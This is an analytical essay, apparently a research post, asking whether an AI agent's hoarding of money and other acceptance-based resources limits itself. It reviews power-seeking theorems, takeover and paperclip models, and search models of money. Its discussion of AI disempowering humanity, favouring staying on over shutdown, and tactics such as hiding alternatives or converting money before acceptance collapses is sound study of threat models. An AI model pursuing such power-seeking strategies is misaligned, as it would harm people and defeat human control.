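# Does acquiring resources limit itself when the resources depend on other people's acceptance?

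## The question and the ideas it rests on

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as resources and self-preservation, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI start from this claim. If more resources help with nearly any goal, a capable artificial agent will probably try to gather them, whatever its makers intended. Some resources, such as diesel, work whether or not other people approve of their owner, but socially constructed resources, such as money, shares, legal title and votes on a ledger, help their holder only while other people accept, recognise or enforce them. An agent that gathers nearly all of a socially constructed resource may leave everyone else with little reason to keep accepting it.

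Suppose six housemates play poker for plastic counters, which they also use to pay one another for cooking and washing-up. After a month, one of them holds 95 of the 100 counters. The winner is now a dominant holder, meaning someone with so much of a resource that their choices change its value. The other five can borrow from the winner, wait for the winner to start spending, or leave and start a new game with matchsticks. If they switch to matchsticks and use them to pay for dinner too, the 95 counters will buy nothing.

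Whether it is a mistake to win every chip at a casino table depends on the kind of chip. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 12, Chips and Tokens* (2026) treats an ordinary chip as evidence of a debt that the casino owes to whoever holds it, and requires the casino to promptly redeem its patrons' chips by cash or check. A player who wins them all can therefore still cash them in after the other players go home. Tournament chips look very similar, but under the same rules they must carry the words "No Cash Value" on each side, and players may not use them for anything outside the tournament or promotion.

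### Why capable agents might seek power

The argument that AI agents will seek power has four steps, in the outline that Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives:

1. Power raises the chance of achieving almost any final goal. Resources count as a form of power, and so do information and simply staying in operation.
2. An agent that chooses its means well will therefore tend to pursue power, even if nobody gave it that aim.
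3. Developers cannot be very confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have trained the tendency out of it.
4. An agent with superhuman abilities that pursues power could disempower humanity, or use what it gains for goals that are catastrophic for people.

The first step, that power is useful, looks close to a truism. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) calls power useful "almost by definition" and counts acquiring resources as a form of power-seeking because more resources tend to be useful.

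Critics focus on the inference that agents will pursue resources because resources are useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The argument must also show that agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Wanting some power does not imply wanting that much, since most people want to be paid each month but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad thinks that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish that agents would pursue power to that degree.

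Thorstad stays out of the bank because of his scruples. The housemate with 95 counters may have a purely selfish reason to hold back, which an agent without scruples could share. Tarsney's conclusion makes this reason more pressing. He finds that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. But when a resource depends on other people's acceptance, the fewest other people have a stake in keeping it going when one agent holds nearly all of it.

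### How acceptance gives a thing its value

Aristotle remarked that money exists by law and not by nature, and that "it is in our power to change it and make it useless". In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis published the modern account of how such arrangements hold together, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as still arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. For example, two friends want to dine together and can go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same restaurant and 0 otherwise.

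A convention is a regularity that solves a recurring problem of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition in full. A regularity R is a convention in a population when the following facts are common knowledge there (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow R.
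3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. If all but one person follow R, everyone prefers that the last one follow it too.
5. The same would be true of some alternative, R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R.

Let R be the practice of taking dollars in payment. A shopkeeper takes them because her suppliers will take them from her, and she would lose by being the only one to refuse. The fifth condition guarantees that something else could do the same job, so people could always abandon R in principle. Abandoning it is hard because, under the same condition, the alternative works only when almost everyone else has moved to it. A housemate who is the only one offering matchsticks gets no dinner for them.

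Lewis's third condition is harder to meet as holdings grow lopsided, since the owner of 95 counters and the owner of one will rank a switch to matchsticks differently. The convention can still survive. In a variant of the restaurant game, one friend gets 2 at Luigi's and the other gets 1, with the payoffs reversed at Fabio's and both getting 0 if they split up. The friend who gets only 1 at Luigi's still goes, because dining alone at Fabio's is worth nothing to her. Now suppose she can also stay home, an outside option worth 0.3, and her payoff at Luigi's shrinks. She keeps coming at 0.4 and stops at 0.2. A dominant holder likewise depends on how the others' position compares with what they could get elsewhere, and a very unequal arrangement can last a long time if their alternatives are bad enough.

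Property fits Lewis's account less well than money does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this objection from the economist Robert Sugden, who models property as a contest over an object in which people settle on the rule "fight for what you already hold, give way over what someone else holds". Everyone following that rule would rather the others gave up their things without a fight. The rule survives only while a challenger expects to lose more by fighting than by yielding. People who own almost nothing may have less to lose from a fight, but they may also be worse equipped for one.

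Searle argues in *Human Social Reality and Language* that a twenty-euro note and a president can perform their functions only because people collectively accept that they have a certain status. A pocket knife, a pair of shoes and a car, by contrast, work through their physical structure. Searle calls functions that depend on this acceptance status functions, and the rule behind them has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper with certain markings (X) counts as a dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). Most money, however, is a record that a bank keeps rather than a piece of paper, and a corporation is not a physical thing, though it may occupy buildings.

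Searle holds that the whole purpose of status functions is to create power, in the form of rights and obligations. People keep a convention of the kind Lewis describes because each of them gains by it, but people who recognise one of Searle's obligations have a reason to act that does not depend on what they want. So a debtor may go on paying a creditor long after the arrangement has stopped doing the debtor any good. If Searle is right about how people treat money and property, they can go on accepting an arrangement after it stops benefiting them, and a dominant holder can acquire more before anyone leaves.

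Even money depends on more than acceptance. Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, takes up the philosopher Francesco Guala's point that a thing must also do what money does. If a town's shops are empty, a banknote is of little use there, even if everyone agrees that it is legal tender.

David Hume applied similar reasoning to political authority in the eighteenth century. His essay *Of the First Principles of Government* argues that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his own guards. Hume thought a government was very secure if the people who held the force believed in its advantages, so a ruler did not need everybody's good opinion. The argument assumes that guards have opinions, and a ruler with reliable machines for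 guards would have fewer people to persuade.

### Sorting resources by whom they depend on

These accounts suggest a rough ordering of resources by whose cooperation the holder needs.

| Kind of resource | Examples | Whose cooperation it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Energy, matter, a working machine | Nobody's, so long as the holder can run it and keep others away |
| Enforced claim | Title to land, shares, a casino chip | A court, registrar or company that will act on the claim |
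| Valued by acceptance alone | Fiat money (money that no issuer promises to redeem), tokens on a ledger | The next person to whom the holder offers it |
| Standing | Office, command, reputation | Followers, above all the armed ones |

An enforced claim can remain effective despite strong dislike. A landlord whom every tenant detests still collects the rent if bailiffs enforce payment, whereas the owner of an unwanted token has no authority to make others accept it. Fiat money falls between the two because its holders can also use it to pay taxes and settle debts, and a state that demands taxes in its own currency gives people a reason to want some.

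Standing is the oddest of the four because it does not come in interchangeable units. Hume noted that a sultan was master of any individual's life and fortune but could not impose a new tax, while a French king could tax as he pleased but would have run a risk by attacking individuals. Each had plenty of authority, but neither could use it to do what the other could. Wealth does not automatically bring authority either. Hume thought that a rich class might go for ages without political power if the constitution gave it none, but that even a small share would let it extend its authority until its power matched its property.

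Almost every valuable resource depends partly on physical things and partly on other people's acceptance. A data centre is a physical resource, but its owner holds the land by title, the technicians come for wages, and the electricity arrives under a contract with a utility that can cut the line. Without the title, the staff and the contract, the owner has a building full of processors that will run only until the backup fuel is gone. Similarly, a banknote buys things because people accept it, but Larue points out that it can also light a fire. Searle holds that every institutional fact belongs to a large network of others, which implies that a holder can lose the use of something because of a failure several links away.

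A holder who fears losing acceptance can try conversion, which means exchanging socially constructed resources, such as money, for physical ones, such as generators, or for capacities that no longer need anyone's consent. But the holder has to convert while sellers still want the money.

### Five limits and three outcomes

A fall in the value of each unit is not enough to make accumulation self-limiting. If an agent holds *h* units and each can do *v* for it, the whole holding is worth *h × v*, and a drop in *v* hurts only when it outweighs the rise in *h*. Going from 80 counters to 90 still pays unless each counter loses more than a ninth of its usefulness. Going from 98 to 99 stops paying as soon as each loses a little over one per cent. When the supply is fixed, then, the last few units add so little that a small loss of acceptance can cancel the gain. Accumulation could run into a limit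 in at least five ways:

- Satiation: a shareholder with 51 per cent of the votes already wins every ordinary resolution and gets little from buying more.
- Price impact: a trader who owns most of a metal cannot sell it at the quoted price, because the selling itself drives the price down.
- Abandonment: the housemates switch to matchsticks.
- Expropriation or a change of rules: the housemates vote that nobody may keep more than 30 counters.
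- Loss of production: a lender ends up with all the money in a village, and the bankrupt baker has stopped baking.

Satiation happens when the holder has had enough of a resource that is still as good as ever, and it can happen with diesel as easily as with dollars. Abandonment and expropriation depend on what other people do, which a clever holder can foresee and try to prevent. An agent that expects the others to abandon the counters once it holds 90 has a reason to stop at 80, but it has an equally good reason to hide the matchsticks they could use instead.

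Three different endings are easily confused. In the first, the holder loses, as the housemate does when the counters can no longer be used to buy dinner. In the second, the system breaks down but the holder is fine. Nevada's rules allow a small version of this, since a casino that closes must normally keep redeeming its chips for at least 120 days, so a big winner can still cash in after the casino has closed. In the third, the system keeps running and everyone else loses, because they have nowhere else to go and keep playing on borrowed counters.

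Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve under Franklin Roosevelt, compared the American economy before the Depression to a poker game whose losers could stay in only by borrowing. "When their credit ran out, the game stopped," he wrote in 1951. Bicycle Retailer's *The 5th Spot* (2008) reprinted the passage. It describes how the system broke down but leaves open how the winners fared, which is what matters to an agent that cares only about its own goals. A currency's collapse gives such an agent a reason for restraint only if the largest holders still held the currency when it failed.

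## What the power-seeking arguments assume about resources

The first arguments that AI agents would gather resources were mostly about physical ones. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would try to acquire resources and use them efficiently, protect themselves, and guard their goals against modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, describes systems that make every joule, atom, bit of storage and moment of existence count towards their goals. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the argument into the instrumental convergence thesis. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, which summarises both authors, lists time, space, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) as resources that an agent could turn into hardware, backups and protection to pursue almost any goal.

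None of these resources stops working because one agent has too much of it. An agent that owned all the energy in the solar system could still use any of it to run a motor.

Self-Aware Systems also describes a "resource balance principle", under which an agent should divide its resources among its parts so that one more unit would do equal good in any of them. The same reasoning extends to what an agent should collect. A housemate who can spend an hour either winning another poker counter or fetching another can of diesel should fetch the diesel once it would be more useful than the counter. An efficient agent would therefore collect counters more slowly as they became less useful, even without a rule against hoarding. But it would have to know how useful the next counter would be, which depends on the other housemates.

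People, as an evolved social species, may well also care about reputation and resent free-riders, while an artificial agent need not care about either for its own sake. A person with 95 of the 100 counters might hand some back out of embarrassment. An agent that felt no embarrassment would have a reason to do so only if it noticed that the others' resentment was about to end the game.

### A model in which resources never hurt

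*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical version of Omohundro's argument. Its model universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores each region's final state and picks the plan with the highest total score.

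Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, every best plan will still extract resources from that region when two conditions hold. The agent must be able to collect the resources without a permanent loss of resources, as with solar panels that eventually return the energy used to make them, and the extra resources must let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Even an agent that cares a little about the region will extract resources from it if the gain elsewhere is big enough.

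Their toy example has regions made of bits and an agent that wants the bits to be 1s. The agent can burn a bit, permanently destroying it, to get one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1. If the agent does not value one region, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

A unit of energy in this example does the same work whether the agent has one unit or a million. But the general model can also represent resources that aren't physical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use it to represent technology, and it could also represent money. They justify accumulation by saying that resources are "never detrimental", since they can only add to what the agent is free to do. The model supports this claim because the agent can leave any resource unused.

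Leaving counters unused does not help a poker winner in the same way. If the winner locks 60 of the 95 counters in a drawer, the other five housemates still have only one each, so they have as much reason as before to switch to matchsticks.

The model can represent part of this. The five housemates could be a region whose state includes whether they still accept counters, so that winning the last few counters makes later payments useless. An agent that foresaw this would stop in time. But a region in this model changes only in response to the agent's actions there and the resources it brings. The model therefore cannot represent people in one town losing confidence in a currency because of news from another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can handle other agents only by assuming that their agent already has some general method of predicting the results of its actions.

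Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the missing condition precisely. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent before it acquires something, and Π₂ the larger set afterwards. Then

best value attainable in Π₂ ≥ best value attainable in Π₁

so long as the old plans keep their values and remain available at no extra cost. They add that real acquisition may take time, change the environment, or provoke responses that reduce its value.

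Suppose a housemate has 80 counters and plans to pay three of them for dinner tonight. Buying a can of diesel from a garage doesn't affect that plan, but winning 15 more counters may ruin it, because the cook may no longer want any. The inequality still holds when an agent only gains options, but winning those counters can also take an option away.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would. They also offer this as an answer to writers who expect advanced AI to cooperate with people because trade is profitable. But what force brings in depends on the resource. A captured steel mill still makes steel if the captor can run it, while captured money is useful only if somebody is still willing to sell.

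### Power as an average over many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, without relying on a list of resources. It studies power in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions move it between a finite number of states. A goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number, the reward, to every state.

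To find the power of a state, one works out the best score the agent could get from there under each of many possible goals and takes the average. In symbols:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward attainable from state s under the reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change that it is already in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

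Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If a patient agent can choose between two states to settle in, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three to choose from, it is 3/4.

The main argument relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left to a single end state, L, or right to a junction that leads to either of two end states, R1 and R2. If a goal gives L the highest reward, swapping the rewards of L and R1 produces a goal for which going right is best. Every goal that favours left has a partner like this, so going left can never be the best choice for most of the goals produced by reshuffling the rewards. L comes first in two of the six possible rankings of the three states, and R1 or R2 comes first in the other four.

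Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result for environments where one choice offers a relabelled copy of everything another offers, and perhaps more. Models often represent being switched off as a single state with no exit, so most goals in those models favour staying on.

The power-seeking arguments are consistent with a hoard becoming worthless. Suppose a housemate with 80 counters can settle into any of three arrangements, by paying the others to cook, clean or repair the car. If the housemate wins the rest of the counters, the others stop accepting them, and the only arrangement left is living on toast. With random rewards, the power of having 80 counters is 3/4 and the power of having all 100 is 1/2. Toast is the best of the four arrangements for only one goal in four, so the theorem implies that stopping at 80 is better for most goals.

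The step from "seeks power" to "gathers money" fails. Turner and colleagues take that step informally. They illustrate their definition with "money is power" and conjecture, without proof, that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. That may well be true of energy, but for money it also requires that having more always lets the agent do more.

The power of a dead hoard also depends on how one describes the states. The owner of 100 useless counters can stack them in many patterns, and if each pattern counts as a separate state with its own random reward, the hoard offers enormous power. Thorstad raises a related objection with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as stages in counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state and is big enough, the symmetry argument implies that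 most goals favour going there. If one replies that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, the number of states no longer shows much about shutdown either. Giving dead counters a low score requires a similar judgement, that dinners matter and stacking patterns do not.

More power is not always the better choice, even by this measure. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with access to three end states, while a more direct route leads to a state with access to only two of them. The longer route leads to more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is better for only one goal in three, because an agent that wants either of the other two end states can get there by the shorter route. Gathering money can also be a detour, since an agent that wants paperclips and already has wire may have no reason to gather money first.

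The definition also assumes that the agent knows its best plan. It would be odd to say that someone has the power to win the lottery just because they could pick the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the measure, based on the best plan the agent knows. An agent that knew the 91st counter would make its housemates switch to matchsticks could stop at 90, while one that had to guess would either stop earlier or risk the whole pile.

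*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many suboptimal decision procedures and shows that the tendency to seek power strengthens as the amount of power at stake rises. Turner expects AI agents with badly specified goals to take resources from people because resources are limited. Land and sunlight are limited, but the housemates could make a new currency from anything in a kitchen drawer if they agreed to use it.

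### Money as an all-purpose resource

Tarsney compares situations by the gambles they offer, where a gamble is the set of probabilities that a plan gives to the possible outcomes. In his strongest sense of "more powerful", one situation is more powerful than another if it offers every gamble the other does and lets the agent adjust each one at least slightly in any direction. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then choose the more powerful situation, because there it can shift a little probability towards an outcome it likes better.

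He suggests that money, energy and computing power might give an agent power of this kind, because they could make it more likely to succeed at whatever it tried. He also grants that treating them as helpful for any goal involves "quite a bit of idealization". The idealisation is larger for money than for a resource like diesel. Extra diesel may not help an agent that wants a quiet garden, but it rarely makes anything else harder to get. Extra money can remove gambles that were available to the agent when it had less, if it drives the sellers away.

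When each of two situations offers something the other lacks, there may be no fact about which gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. In one of his examples, there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent happy with three of the four outcomes is certain to succeed in the first situation and has a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance in the first and a 1/2 chance in the second.

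An agent may have to choose between a basement full of diesel and a pile of money that other people accept. The diesel protects its owner against the worst outcomes, such as a freezing winter without electricity, while the money is better for getting one particular thing. We cannot predict which the agent will hold, or how willing it will be to swap one for the other, without knowing what it wants.

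Absolute power, the case in which Tarsney's predictions are strongest, means being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that owns all 100 counters does not have absolute power, and may have no power at all. An agent with absolute power could make the housemates go on accepting counters, but it would not need counters because it could make dinner appear. The prospect of losing acceptance gives an agent a reason for restraint only if it is rich enough to damage the currency but still needs things that others will not hand over without payment.

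Power does not always come at other people's expense, either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. They all have absolute power over the toppings at the same time. That power consists entirely of the others' willingness to go along, so a friend who insisted on an unpopular topping every week might lose it.

### From useful to pursued

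Thorstad uses the name Goal Realization for the claim that certain things help with many goals, Goal Pursuit for the claim that many agents would go after them, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for the claim that they would go after enough to disempower humanity permanently. If people abandon a currency once one agent holds too much of it, Goal Realization is false of any money beyond that point. Goal Pursuit can still be true, because an agent may want a great deal of money but stop before reaching that point. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on whether disempowering people takes less money than one agent can hold before they stop accepting it. If an agent with 60 per cent of all the money could buy the power stations and hire the police, a limit at 90 per cent would not prevent it from doing so.

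Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that capable agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. For example, money buys nothing when nobody is left to sell. The argument is weaker for an agent that can make everything it needs or trade with other AIs.

Thorstad also objects to arguments that count possible goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those outcomes gives a well-defined set of preferences, but he does not think he could easily have ended up with it. Training similarly steers an AI towards some goals and away from others, so what is true of most possible goals may be weak evidence about the agents that developers build.

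That objection can imply more hoarding as well as less. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. He doubts that systems with much broader training would make such a crude mistake. But an agent that did come to value money for its own sake would have no reason to stop collecting it when it became worthless.

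### Taking by strength

All these models have a single decision-maker and treat other people as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. They point to experiments with a different measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions determine what it will observe later. In a two-player game, an agent that tried to minimise the human player's empowerment behaved like an adversary, while agents that tried to maximise it were helpful. Someone who dominates a currency would want to combine the two, so that other people can do a lot with the currency but very little without it.

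In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Gans asks whether an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would end up with everything. He borrows a model called the jungle economy, in which the strong take from the weak instead of trading with them. Each human has a strength from 0 to 1 and owns some of a fixed total of resources. Anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without using up any resources, and nobody can team up. The AI begins with nothing.

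Gans's Proposition 1 covers an AI that is already stronger than every human. If the AI would still gain from the last unit of resources, the only equilibrium is one in which it takes them all. Paperclips require certain metals, so a paperclip maker may have no use for a forest, and would then not meet this condition. But it can invest in ways to make paperclips from other materials, and it should keep investing until one more unit spent on research makes only one more unit usable.

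Gans next assumes that the AI must also use resources to gain strength. Reaching strength *y* uses c(*y*) and lets the AI take everything that people weaker than *y* own. Proposition 2 gives conditions under which the AI acquires the maximum strength. The simplest is that each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses.

Suppose the resources are spread evenly, so that an AI of strength *y* takes a share *y* of the total, and suppose that reaching this strength uses up k·*y*², where a higher k means the same strength uses up more resources. The AI is left with *y* − k·*y*². A small increase in strength brings in resources at a rate of 1 and uses them up at a rate of 2k·*y*. The AI therefore stops at *y* = 1/(2k) when k exceeds 0.5, and takes everything otherwise.

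| k | Share taken | Spent on strength | Left for paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

When k is 1, the AI leaves the stronger half of humanity alone because overpowering them would use more resources than they own. The resources it has already taken are still as useful as before, so this limit comes from the resources needed to overpower people and would apply to diesel as much as to money.

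Lost acceptance can limit acquisition even if strength costs nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit loses usefulness in proportion to the share one agent holds, so that a holding of *y* is worth *y* × (1 − *y*). That value peaks at one half. When k is 0.25, the AI stops at 40 per cent, whereas in Gans's version it would take everything. The straight-line fall in usefulness is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If people accepted any concentration below 95 per cent and then all withdrew their acceptance at once, an AI with the same costs would stop just short of 95 per cent.

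The assumption that agents can't form gangs also matters, because five housemates who are each weaker than the winner might overpower the winner together, and abandoning a currency works best when people do it together. Gans also assumes that the total amount of resources stays fixed however much the AI seizes, so in his model the AI's victims never stop producing.

### Delegating to something stronger

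Gans's main result gives a different reason for restraint. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with more specialised goals, and that gaining strength requires a specialist in gaining strength. A paperclip maker that wants to overpower people must therefore switch on a separate AI that has a different goal and will become stronger than it is. The paperclip maker would have the same problem controlling this specialist that humans have controlling it. The specialist would take the paperclip maker's resources, and no paperclips would be made. Gans concludes in Proposition 3 that the paperclip maker, foreseeing this, never switches the specialist on.

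It would still employ research AIs, because they do not gain strength and it can withhold resources from them. Gans infers that such AIs would remain too weak to take anything, would acquire resources only through voluntary trade, and could not make humans worse off.

Gans's argument depends on the assumption that improvement requires building a separate agent. He defends it by appeal to the division of labour, since a specialist should learn faster than a generalist. But he accepts that an AI might gain some strength on its own, so it could still improve without building another agent, though more slowly. An agent can also become stronger by buying locks, generators and more processors, none of which has goals of its own. Turner notes that an AI might run copies of itself on thousands of machines. If the copies kept the original goal, they would pose little threat to a paperclip maker, because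 its goal does not depend on who makes the paperclips.

Omohundro's argument further challenges the assumption. If advanced agents try to protect their goals from modification, they will work hard to find ways of improving themselves without changing what they want. Gans acknowledges that an integrated AI, which could learn while staying committed to its original goal, would restore the result that the AI may take everything. He says his paper cannot settle whether such an AI is possible.

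He also considers whether the paperclip maker could instruct its specialist to hand over whatever it seizes. He answers that the specialist could never be certain that its work was finished. Since being switched off is irreversible, the specialist would keep running and gathering strength, using resources that could have become paperclips. That explains why some resources would be lost, but Proposition 3 requires that the paperclip maker end up with nothing.

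Even a small chance of loyalty could change the decision. Suppose a paperclip maker owns 1 per cent of all resources, and its specialist will either deliver everything or steal everything. If the paperclip maker cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it should switch the specialist on whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1 per cent. The restraint Gans describes is therefore weakest for agents that own very little, as his AI does at the start.

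If Gans is nevertheless right that AIs have to buy what they need, one of them could still end up with most of a currency through voluntary trade, as a poker player can end up with most of the chips. But his jungle model contains no money, so none of its results depend on whether sellers would keep accepting payment from a buyer who already had most of the currency.

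## What search models of money say about a dominant holder

Gans's AI takes what it needs by strength, so his model doesn't need to explain why a seller would give up something useful for an object whose only use is paying someone else. Search models of money are meant to explain this. In these models, people meet in random pairs and decide at each meeting whether to trade. The economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright developed the standard version between 1989 and 1993, and *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (Rupert, Schindler and colleagues, 2000) builds it up step by step.

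### Why anyone accepts a useless coin

Suppose a town has many thousands of people, and each can make one kind of good. Making it costs *c*, and consuming a good one wants brings a larger benefit, *u*. Nobody wants their own product, and all goods spoil immediately, so a baker cannot keep a loaf to swap later. If a baker who wants shoes meets a cobbler, the cobbler also wants bread with probability *y*, and then they barter. Otherwise they need another way to trade.

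A fraction *M* of the townspeople start with one coin each. The coins have no use except as payment. To keep the model simple, nobody can hold more than one coin, and people who have a coin cannot produce anything until they spend it. The townspeople are all strangers to one another, so nobody sells on credit.

Let π be the probability that a seller accepts a coin, and let *r* be the rate at which people discount the future. V₁ is the lifetime value of being a person with a coin, and V₀ is the lifetime value of being a person without one. If each person meets, on average, one maker of something they want per period, then

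r × V₁ = (1 − M) × π × (u + V₀ − V₁)

r × V₀ = (1 − M) × y × (u − c) + M × π × (V₁ − V₀ − c)

People with a coin can buy only from people without one, so the first equation contains 1 − M. A purchase gives the buyer utility *u* but leaves them without a coin. In the second equation, a person without a coin can gain by bartering with someone else who has no coin, or by working for someone who has one, which lowers the worker's utility by *c*.

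A seller should accept a coin if V₁ − V₀ is greater than *c*. That is true when other people accept coins with a probability above

π* = y + (r × c) / ((1 − M) × (u − c))

For example, let u = 10, c = 4, r = 0.1 and y = 0.1, and let half the people have coins. The threshold is then about 23 per cent. Sellers should always accept coins if they expect others to accept them more often than that, and always refuse if they expect others to accept them less often. The town therefore has three equilibria: everyone accepts coins, nobody does, or people accept them at exactly the threshold rate and are indifferent between accepting and refusing. Shevchenko and Wright (2002), in *A Simple Search Model of Money with Heterogeneous Agents and Partial Acceptability*, argue that we should not take the third equilibrium seriously. If a few people accepted coins slightly more often by mistake, everyone else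 would do best to always accept them.

The model doesn't determine which equilibrium a town ends up in. Rupert and colleagues also describe a version in which buyers and sellers bargain over how much of a good a coin buys. In that version, a coin's purchasing power can fall to zero only because everyone expects it to, even if no one has hoarded the currency.

The threshold rises with the number of coins. If nine people in ten have a coin, it is 77 per cent, and if more than about 93 per cent have one, nobody should accept coins at all, because there is hardly anyone left to buy from. An excess of coins can make them unacceptable in this model, but a shortage can't, so a hoarder doesn't threaten their acceptance by taking coins out of circulation.

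### What people can do instead

The threshold also rises as barter gets easier. If the cobbler wants bread 60 per cent of the time, a seller will take coins only if she expects others to accept them at least 73 per cent of the time. If he wants bread more than 87 per cent of the time, coins can't circulate.

Credit would be better than coins if everyone could see what everyone else had done in the past. People could then follow the rule "produce for anyone who wants your good, as long as everybody else has always done so", and go back to barter if anyone broke it. Rupert and colleagues show that people would keep to this rule if *r* were no higher than (1 − y) × (u − c) / c, which is 1.35 in the example, far above the 0.1 assumed there. The average lifetime value would be 60 under credit, compared with 16.5 when everyone accepts coins and 6 when people can only barter.

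Money is useful in these models only because people can't trust strangers or look up their histories. The six housemates could replace the counters with a list on the fridge of who cooked and who washed up, but a town of thousands would need a public record that people trusted. So a dominant holder is in a weaker position among people who can keep track of one another.

People also differ in how much they would lose by giving up a currency. In Shevchenko and Wright's model, people vary in their production costs, their patience, and how much they enjoy goods and dislike carrying money. Each person therefore has their own threshold, and accepts money if at least that share of the population does. Making barter easier or adding more coins raises everyone's threshold.

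A small rise in people's thresholds for accepting money can have a large effect. Suppose a town has 100 people. The first accepts coins if at least 1 per cent of people do, the second if at least 2 per cent do, and so on up to the hundredth, who accepts them only if everyone does. At first, all 100 accept coins. Then barter becomes slightly easier, and each threshold rises by one percentage point. The hundredth person stops accepting coins, which leaves 99 per cent. The ninety-ninth now needs 100 per cent, so they stop too, and so on until nobody accepts coins. This case is extreme, since people's thresholds are rarely spaced so evenly, but it illustrates why a dominant holder might get little warning before acceptance collapses.

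### When people stop working for coins

The limit of one coin per person rules out a dominant holder by assumption. *Money Inventories in Search Equilibrium* (Berentsen, 1998) lets people hold any number of coins.

In each period of his model, everyone meets one other person. The probability that this person makes what you want is *q*. Consuming a good brings a benefit of *U*, producing one costs *C*, and people value the next period at δ times the present one, where δ is slightly below 1. Each purchase costs exactly one coin. If Vᵢ is the value of having *i* coins, then a person with *i* coins should work for another when

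δ × (Vᵢ₊₁ − Vᵢ) ≥ C

Each additional coin is worth less to its holder than the one before. Someone with no coins can spend their first one as soon as they meet the right seller, but someone with 50 coins who earns another has to make 50 purchases before they get to it. Because people value later purchases less than earlier ones, at some number of coins, *n*, another is no longer worth the work. People sell their goods for money until they have *n* coins, and then they refuse to.

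Berentsen proves that an equilibrium with a limit of *n* coins exists for some quantity of money if

C < U × (δq / (1 − δ + δq))ⁿ

The fraction in brackets is the factor by which a benefit is reduced, on average, when a person has to wait to meet a suitable seller who is willing to trade. Raising it to the power *n* gives the factor for *n* such waits, so the right-hand side is the value today of what the *n*th coin will buy. With U = 1, δ = 0.95 and q = 1/3, the fraction is 0.864. The condition then allows limits of up to 3 coins if producing a good costs 0.6, and up to 6 if it costs 0.4.

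These limits are small because the people in the example are impatient. The table gives the highest limit the condition allows for other values.

| Value of next period (δ) | C = 0.6 | C = 0.4 | C = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 6 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 17 | 30 | 184 |
| 0.999 | 170 | 305 | 1,841 |

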